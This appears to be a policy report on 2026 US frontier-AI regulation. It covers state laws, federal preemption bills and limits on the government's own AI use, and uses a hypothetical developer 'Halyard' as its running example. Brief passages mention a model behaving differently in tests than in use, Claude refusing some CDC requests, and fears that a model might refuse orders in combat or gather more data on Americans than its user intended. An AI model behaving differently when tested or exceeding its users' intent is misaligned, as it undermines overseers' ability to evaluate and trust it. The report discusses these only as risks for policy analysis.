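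Illinois also copied much of California's law in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Like the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, the Illinois audit would check whether Halyard kept its promises.

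| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Officials responsible | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |

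California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that both states require developers to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

### Whether the three laws conflict

Law firms disagree about whether these state laws form a consistent standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a de facto national standard. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork".

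A company can meet the main duties of the California, New York and Illinois laws at the same time, so those duties don't conflict in the strict sense. Halyard can write one framework for California and New York, because the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Illinois it can put the required information in the system card it already publishes, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. An incident report that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day one. Neither California nor New York law stops Halyard from hiring the auditor that Illinois requires.

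The laws do create duplication. Halyard might have to report the same incident to offices in three states, each with its own form, and keep its ownership filings current in two of them. This is a small nuisance for companies of this size. Even if the Illinois audit cost $1 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company required to buy one.

Supporters of a single standard have more reason to worry about future laws. New York's regulator can now write rules that have no counterpart in California. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and that "states may move faster than Congress". A real conflict could arise if one state required Halyard to publish how its chemical weapons filter works so that researchers could check it, and another state banned publication because criminals might read it.

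So far, though, state legislators have mostly copied one another. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. SB 53 could also reduce duplication, because it lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter.

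### Ceilings and floors

Congress can override state laws even when they don't conflict with a federal one. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding to the federal duties on a subject, or a floor, which is a minimum that every developer must meet and that states may add to.

Congress could also override only the state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Like a federal floor, this would let states keep stricter laws, but it would also spare companies duplicate paperwork under the weaker ones. Federal medical privacy rules work roughly this way. They override a contrary state law unless it protects patients' privacy more strictly.

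It is hard to decide which law is weaker. The FRONTIER Act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher potential fines than SB 53, but only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might discard SB 53 entirely, while one that compared them provision by provision would keep its whistleblower protections. Congress would need to specify which comparison courts should make.

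Both sides cite the Clean Air Act. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, uses it as a model of a federal baseline that states can exceed. Representative Trahan's office cited it as a precedent for the June draft's plan to have federal and state officials share enforcement. Under the Act, states can set stricter limits for factories, but only California can seek permission to set its own emission standards for new cars, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. A frontier model is more like a car than a factory because its developer sells the same product in every state.

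### The case for one national rule

Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and the next month he signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" one (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order used federal funding as leverage. It directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband program's funds from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

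Supporters in Congress emphasize competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that the US could fall behind because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The three frontier laws are weak evidence for this concern, since a developer can comply with all of them at once. Many other state AI laws cover chatbots, hiring or deepfakes, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those in place.

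National security gives Congress a better reason to act. A state regulator can't compare H-4's answers about nuclear weapons with classified designs, and has no intelligence service to warn it about foreign hackers. This is an argument for adding federal oversight, but federal examiners could test H-4 while SB 53 remained in force. It would be an argument for a ceiling on state rules only if those rules interfered with federal oversight, for example by forcing Halyard to disclose a weakness that federal officials wanted to keep secret until engineers had fixed it.

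In Congress, preemption also gives Republicans who dislike regulation something in return for new federal duties. Obernolte had supported a 2025 proposal to suspend most state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Two software and technology trade associations backed the June draft, which paired a narrower bar on state laws with binding safety rules. But some conservatives oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

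### The June draft and Bullock's objection

For three years, the Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. States could still have applied general laws, such as those on civil rights, and regulated how people use AI after its release. People harmed by a model could still have sued.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, and uses "preempt" for two other California laws. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. SB 942, part of which the draft would have displaced, requires watermarks on some AI-generated media. Both words mean that a state could no longer enforce its own law, although the draft would have let its attorney general enforce the federal replacement.

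Opponents doubted that anyone could separate development from use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) points out that the developer controls the training data, fine-tuning and safety techniques. If a hiring tool discriminates because of how a company trained the underlying model, the employer using it may be unable to fix it. A state that can regulate only the employer has little power over the cause.

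*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that labor unions also objected, and that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) took the less common position that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written.

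Bullock favors a federal framework partly because the state laws are limited. California can't make a company say anything meaningful in its safety plan, and he gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms. In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors, and SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write rules on conflicts of interest or audit quality. He expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. New York's regulator can write rules, but he doubts that a state financial agency can supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

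He also thinks AI may create very serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. He believes that only the federal government could handle them, and that it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. He therefore wants it to start now, even under a Commerce Secretary who has shown little interest in AI safety.

Bullock objects that the preemption clause could override too much state law. "Specifically regulating" is a new phrase in preemption law, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. He expects them to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law prevented states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the court held that the sales ban effectively regulated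 how slaughterhouses operated. A law on the safety of children's chatbots could fail for the same reason if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have overridden a Colorado law on automated decisions and parts of Texas law that prohibit developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He worries even more about laws that states have not written yet. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so three years without new state laws could leave the country with a 2026 framework while the models became far more dangerous.

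Trahan's office answered the worry about permanence by arguing that the expiry date would force Congress to revisit the subject. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired on the same date. If Congress failed to renew them, developers would have been subject only to the rules that states could still enforce.

Bullock would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. He also criticized people who rejected the draft outright, arguing that without a law the executive branch would keep improvising, as it did with Fable 5.

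### The FRONTIER Act's narrower bar

The July bill comes close to the trade Bullock wanted. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It expressly preserves laws protecting minors and rules on a state's own use of AI. California's law on training data would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

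The bar has no expiry date, and the word "new" leaves it unclear what happens to existing laws. "New" duties could be those a state adopts after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or those that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors say in their summary that the clause is "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the bill forbids states to "enforce" such duties as well as adopt them, which suggests that the sponsors meant to displace all three laws. A court might give the summary little weight, because Congress would be voting on the bill itself.

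If the bar does cover existing laws, those laws would lose force before the federal duties begin. Suppose the bill became law on July 1, 2027. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply that day, but large developers would not need a federal framework or compliance auditor until July 2028. For up to a year, Halyard would have no enforceable duty to publish a safety plan or follow one, although California had required both since January 2026. The first Illinois audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never happen. Congress could close this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

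Some duties would disappear permanently. For example, a frontier developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $700 million on AI over the past three years would count as a large developer in all three states. It would not count as one under the FRONTIER Act because it has spent less than $1 billion, so it would no longer need a framework or an audit.

The ban on state incident-reporting requirements is also broader than the federal duty that replaces them. It covers incidents involving any AI model, including one trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model. If hackers stole a small but dangerous biology model, the Act would not require its developer to tell the federal government, and no state could require the developer to report the theft unless an exception applied.

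In another respect the bar is narrow. It covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but doesn't clearly stop a state from requiring a particular safeguard or prohibiting the release of a dangerous model. A state could argue that it may still pass a ban like New York's original one, or require the kind of kill switch that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has promoted. Developers would reply that such a law interfered with the federal system, and the courts would have to decide.

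State attorneys general who opted in could still enforce the federal rules. But they could not sue a developer for violating the verification rules while the US attorney general was suing it over the same violation, and a later federal suit would pause a state suit already under way. An administration friendly to Halyard could sue first and settle for a small fine, which might also keep the states from suing over that violation.

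### Trahan's rewrite and the SAFE AI outline

Trahan has since moved away from a federal ceiling on state AI laws. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that her new version would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave |
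|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | For three years, laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | General laws, lawsuits over harm, and rules on AI after release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "New substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, and rules on AI use, minors and state purchasing |
| Trahan's rewrite | Less stringent AI laws | Stricter AI laws |
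| SAFE AI outline | None that exceed the federal minimum | Stricter laws |

Anthropic's draft bill is harder to place. The company endorsed SB 53 when there was no federal law to replace it, so the endorsement doesn't show that Anthropic would want to keep SB 53 alongside a federal law.

Under Trahan's approach, Illinois could keep any part of its audit requirement that was stricter than the federal version, and the imaginary developer that had spent $700 million might still need a safety framework. States could also respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But companies could not be sure that a federal law had settled their duties. Halyard would have to watch for new rules in 50 states and might have to go to court to learn whether a state rule was stricter than the federal one.

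Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new House majority could pass her bill without Republican votes, but the bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto it for leaving stricter state laws in place.

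## Limits on the government's own use of AI

The duties discussed so far fall on companies that develop AI. The federal government would enforce many of these duties, but it also buys these companies' models and uses them in benefits offices, intelligence agencies and military operations. Eleven agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office.

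A government that regulates the models it uses can have conflicting motives. Suppose Halyard reports to the Commerce Department that H-4 can find unknown flaws in common software. Commerce would want software companies to fix the flaws, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep one secret and use it to spy on a foreign government. The National Security Agency (NSA) did this with a Windows flaw that later helped spread the NotPetya attack, and reportedly warned Microsoft only after losing control of its tool for exploiting the flaw.

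Buying models also gives the government leverage over their developers. An administration that wants Halyard to drop a restriction on military use can threaten its contracts, and the threat is more serious if the same administration decides whether H-4 stays on the market.

### The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for federal activity

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Halyard's framework, the IVO's assessment and the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders all depend on that definition. If the Army lawfully used H-4 to choose targets for a strike that killed 60 enemy soldiers, the deaths would not qualify as a catastrophe under the bill, although they exceed its threshold of 50.

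Some exclusion of this kind is sensible. Without it, a private verifier might have to judge military operations, and the Secretary of Commerce might have to consider suspending a model during a war. But the exclusion covers every lawful federal activity, not only combat. Even without the exclusion, the bill would not cover surveillance, because reading millions of people's messages doesn't kill anyone or destroy property.

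Halyard would still have to report stolen weights or a loss of control when the government is the customer, because those two triggers don't depend on catastrophic risk.

State law has a similar gap. California's frontier AI law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, contains the same exclusion. So does Illinois bill SB 3261, though the state enacted a different bill. Limits on federal use therefore have to come from elsewhere, and they vary a lot by setting.

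### Civilian agencies

The main rules for civilian agencies are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It replaced guidance from the Biden administration and sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even when a human reviews the output.

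Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted H-4 to recommend decisions on disability claims. It would have to follow these minimum practices:

1. Test H-4 before using it, in conditions that resemble the real work.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the expected benefits, the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Monitor H-4's performance and look for harm after it goes into use.
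4. Train the staff who work with it and make sure that they can oversee it and step in.
5. Give veterans a human review and a chance to appeal when a decision goes against them, where appropriate.
6. Ask users and the public for feedback.

These requirements resemble those the FRONTIER Act places on developers, but they address ordinary harms to individuals, such as a veteran wrongly losing a pension.

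An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Small pilot programs that meet certain conditions are also exempt from the minimum practices.

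Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place, and under the memorandum, they must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply. Most public information about compliance comes from the agencies' own yearly inventories of how they use AI. In the 2024 inventories, under the earlier Biden guidance, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and identified 227 as affecting rights or safety. They had obtained extra time to comply for most of the 227.

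A more recent example is Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration agents use to identify people on the street. In the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed the app as high-impact and already deployed, but had not finished its impact assessment. This does not prove a violation, because the April 2026 deadline had not passed, but it shows that an agency can use a sensitive system on the public for months before completing basic safety work.

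The memorandum doesn't require an outside auditor, and a veteran generally couldn't sue to enforce it. The agency tests its own system, decides whether the system is high-impact, and grants its own waivers. The September accord is stricter, since it at least requires Halyard to hire someone from outside. The memorandum also doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, where the most dangerous uses are likely to be.

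### Nuclear weapons

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress stated in its annual defense act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

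A later president can replace the 2022 policy, and the statement in the defense act carries no penalty and cuts off no funds. In 2023, members of both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose its target, without meaningful human control, but it lapsed in January 2025.

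A ban on automated launch would not solve the harder problem of a president having perhaps only a few minutes to respond to a missile warning that an AI system might have produced. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite alarm about American missiles was false, partly because it showed only five of them. Someone who has learned to trust a usually accurate model might not question its warning in the same way. The word "informing" in the 2022 policy matters because of this risk.

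### Lethal force

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

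That phrase doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and then let the weapon find targets on its own. The main safeguard is that senior officials must review and approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that protect ships from incoming missiles, are exempt because a human may be too slow to approve each shot.

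Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, so a secretary could loosen the policy before telling Congress.

Testing matters because a small error rate can kill many people when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone examines 100 enemy vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones, and correctly classifies 99% of each. It would attack 99 enemy vehicles and 99 civilian ones. The directive requires realistic testing of weapons, but testing a general-purpose model such as H-4 in a weapon raises the same problems as testing it in a safety evaluation, including the chance that it behaves differently in tests than in use.

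### Surveillance of Americans

Existing law covers surveillance more than other government uses of AI, but much of that law predates AI that can read and connect records on a large scale. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, as the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged doing in 2021.

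In the past, the labor needed to analyze personal data gave people some protection. If an analyst needed half an hour to work out a person's habits and friends from a location history, studying a million people would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Enough copies of H-4 could do it in days. The government would then have an ability that legislators probably did not expect it to have, without any change in the law.

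The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but it lapsed without passing the Senate. The bill doesn't mention AI, but limiting the data agencies could buy would also limit what a model could do with it. Lau and colleagues report that interest may grow in January, because Democrats and outside groups have signaled that they will examine agencies' use of AI-powered surveillance tools.

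### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons began in the autumn of 2025. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the two sides' emails and sworn statements.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used its models nor shut them down after delivery, so the prohibitions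 depended on the Pentagon honoring the contract.

While negotiating a new deployment that autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic worried, too, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

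At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defense contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

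Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun cutting off access.

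Some officials did not act as though the company was dangerous. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and, according to news reports cited by the court, the NSA had begun to deploy it.

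### Two rulings on the same facts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. In a four-page memo giving the government's reasons, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim and argued instead that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also said the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

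The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In that order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses. On September 25 a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute is broader than the first.

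| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might sabotage or manipulate the system | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of skipping required procedures | Harmed Anthropic | Harmless error |
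| Result | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The courts also drew different conclusions from Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The appeals court treated such refusals as evidence that Claude might fail during an operation and cause deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

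It is reasonable to worry that a model might refuse an order in combat, and that worry is a good reason to test every vendor's model for unwanted refusals. It is a weaker reason to exclude only Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has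 reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but the injunction still blocks the broader measures.

### The case for leaving lawful uses to elected officials

The government's central argument is that voters elect a president, not Amodei, to command the military. A company may decline to sell to the Pentagon, but if it sells a model and keeps control over some lawful uses, commanders can't be sure what they have bought. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty when the supplier is critical to a mission. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception, though an officer under missile attack could hardly wait for an answer.

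Officials also deny wanting to do what Anthropic fears. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station.

Supporters of military AI add that China and Russia will not accept similar limits. This argument is strongest for weapons that have to react faster than a person can, such as defenses against a swarm of drones. It is much weaker for domestic surveillance, because limits on tracking its own citizens would not cause the United States to lose a war. It is also weak for nuclear launch, because American submarines could retaliate after an attack, so a president has less need to hand a rushed decision to a machine.

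Critics reply that "lawful" is a poor safeguard when the executive branch interprets the law in secret. For years the NSA collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls under orders approved by a secret court. In 2015, two years after the public learned of the program, a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized it. An AI contract that allowed all lawful uses would have permitted that program for as long as the government's lawyers considered it legal.

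They also worry that companies will be punished for refusing government demands. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The American Civil Liberties Union joined CDT in supporting the company, according to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation and Fathom, two of the main supporters of licensed private verifiers, also supported Anthropic. If a developer can lose much of its business for refusing a use it considers unsafe, it may also hesitate to tell the government that a model is unsafe.

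Parnell's statement helps the critics in one respect, because a narrow ban should barely restrict the Pentagon if it does not want to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from lethal decisions. The Pentagon could reply that "mass surveillance" is vague, and that a badly written ban might block ordinary intelligence work, such as searching a foreign terrorist's contacts for an American accomplice. That is a good reason to define the term carefully, which Congress is better placed to do than two parties negotiating a contract in private.

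### Contract, executive policy or statute

The Anthropic dispute shows how little a contract alone can limit the government's use of AI. The company could not detect a violation, and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A complete victory in court would protect Anthropic from punishment, but the government could still use another company's model for the same purposes.

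Contracts are still useful for limits that depend on a particular model. Halyard's engineers may know that H-4 confuses ambulances with military trucks at night, and they can write a limit for that into the terms of sale much faster than Congress can pass a law. It makes less sense for Halyard to decide how much surveillance Americans should have to accept.

Executive policy has the advantage of covering every supplier. OMB's memorandum applies whether an agency uses H-4 or a rival's model, and Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons from any manufacturer. But Hegseth's January memo also applied to every supplier, and it removed restrictions. Executive policy therefore gives little protection against an official who can reverse it in a day.

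A statute would bind later administrations and give courts a text to apply. The Pentagon prefers contracts that allow "all lawful uses", so outlawing a use would also narrow those contracts without renegotiation. Enforcement would still be hard because the most worrying uses are classified, and people who don't know an agency is watching them can't sue over it. Congress would need to require reports to its intelligence and armed services committees, and perhaps give an inspector general access to records of what agencies asked the models to do.

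Statutes, directives and contracts suit different problems. A ban on automated nuclear launch or warrantless mass surveillance reflects a lasting judgment about power, so it belongs in a statute. Standards for testing autonomous weapons will change with the technology and fit better in a directive, though Congress could require notice before a change instead of afterward. Warnings about one model's weaknesses can stay in the contract for that model.

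### What the frontier-safety proposals include

The main frontier-safety proposals focus on developers. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no limit on federal agencies' use of AI in any of the bill's nine sections. The bill would preserve state rules on how states buy and use AI. California could therefore forbid its own police to use H-4 for surveillance, but federal agents working in the state could still use it for that purpose.

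The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the Government Accountability Office evaluate agencies' progress in adopting AI, according to FedScoop. This would measure how quickly agencies were using models but would not prohibit any use. OpenAI's blueprint includes what the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls a "procurement gate", which would tie federal purchases to evaluation. That would affect which models agencies buy, not what they do with them.

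The announcement of the SAFE AI outline by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office does not mention limits on the government's own use of AI. Neither does Anthropic's draft bill, as CNA describes it, even though the company had gone to court over that subject. The omission may be tactical, because a bill that also restricted the military would have to pass through more committees and would give Trump another reason to veto it.

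Congress could limit military AI without first settling who should test H-4. It could add the limits to the annual defense act, which it passes almost every year because the military depends on it. Congress attached its 2024 statement on nuclear safeguards to that act, and in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the next one.
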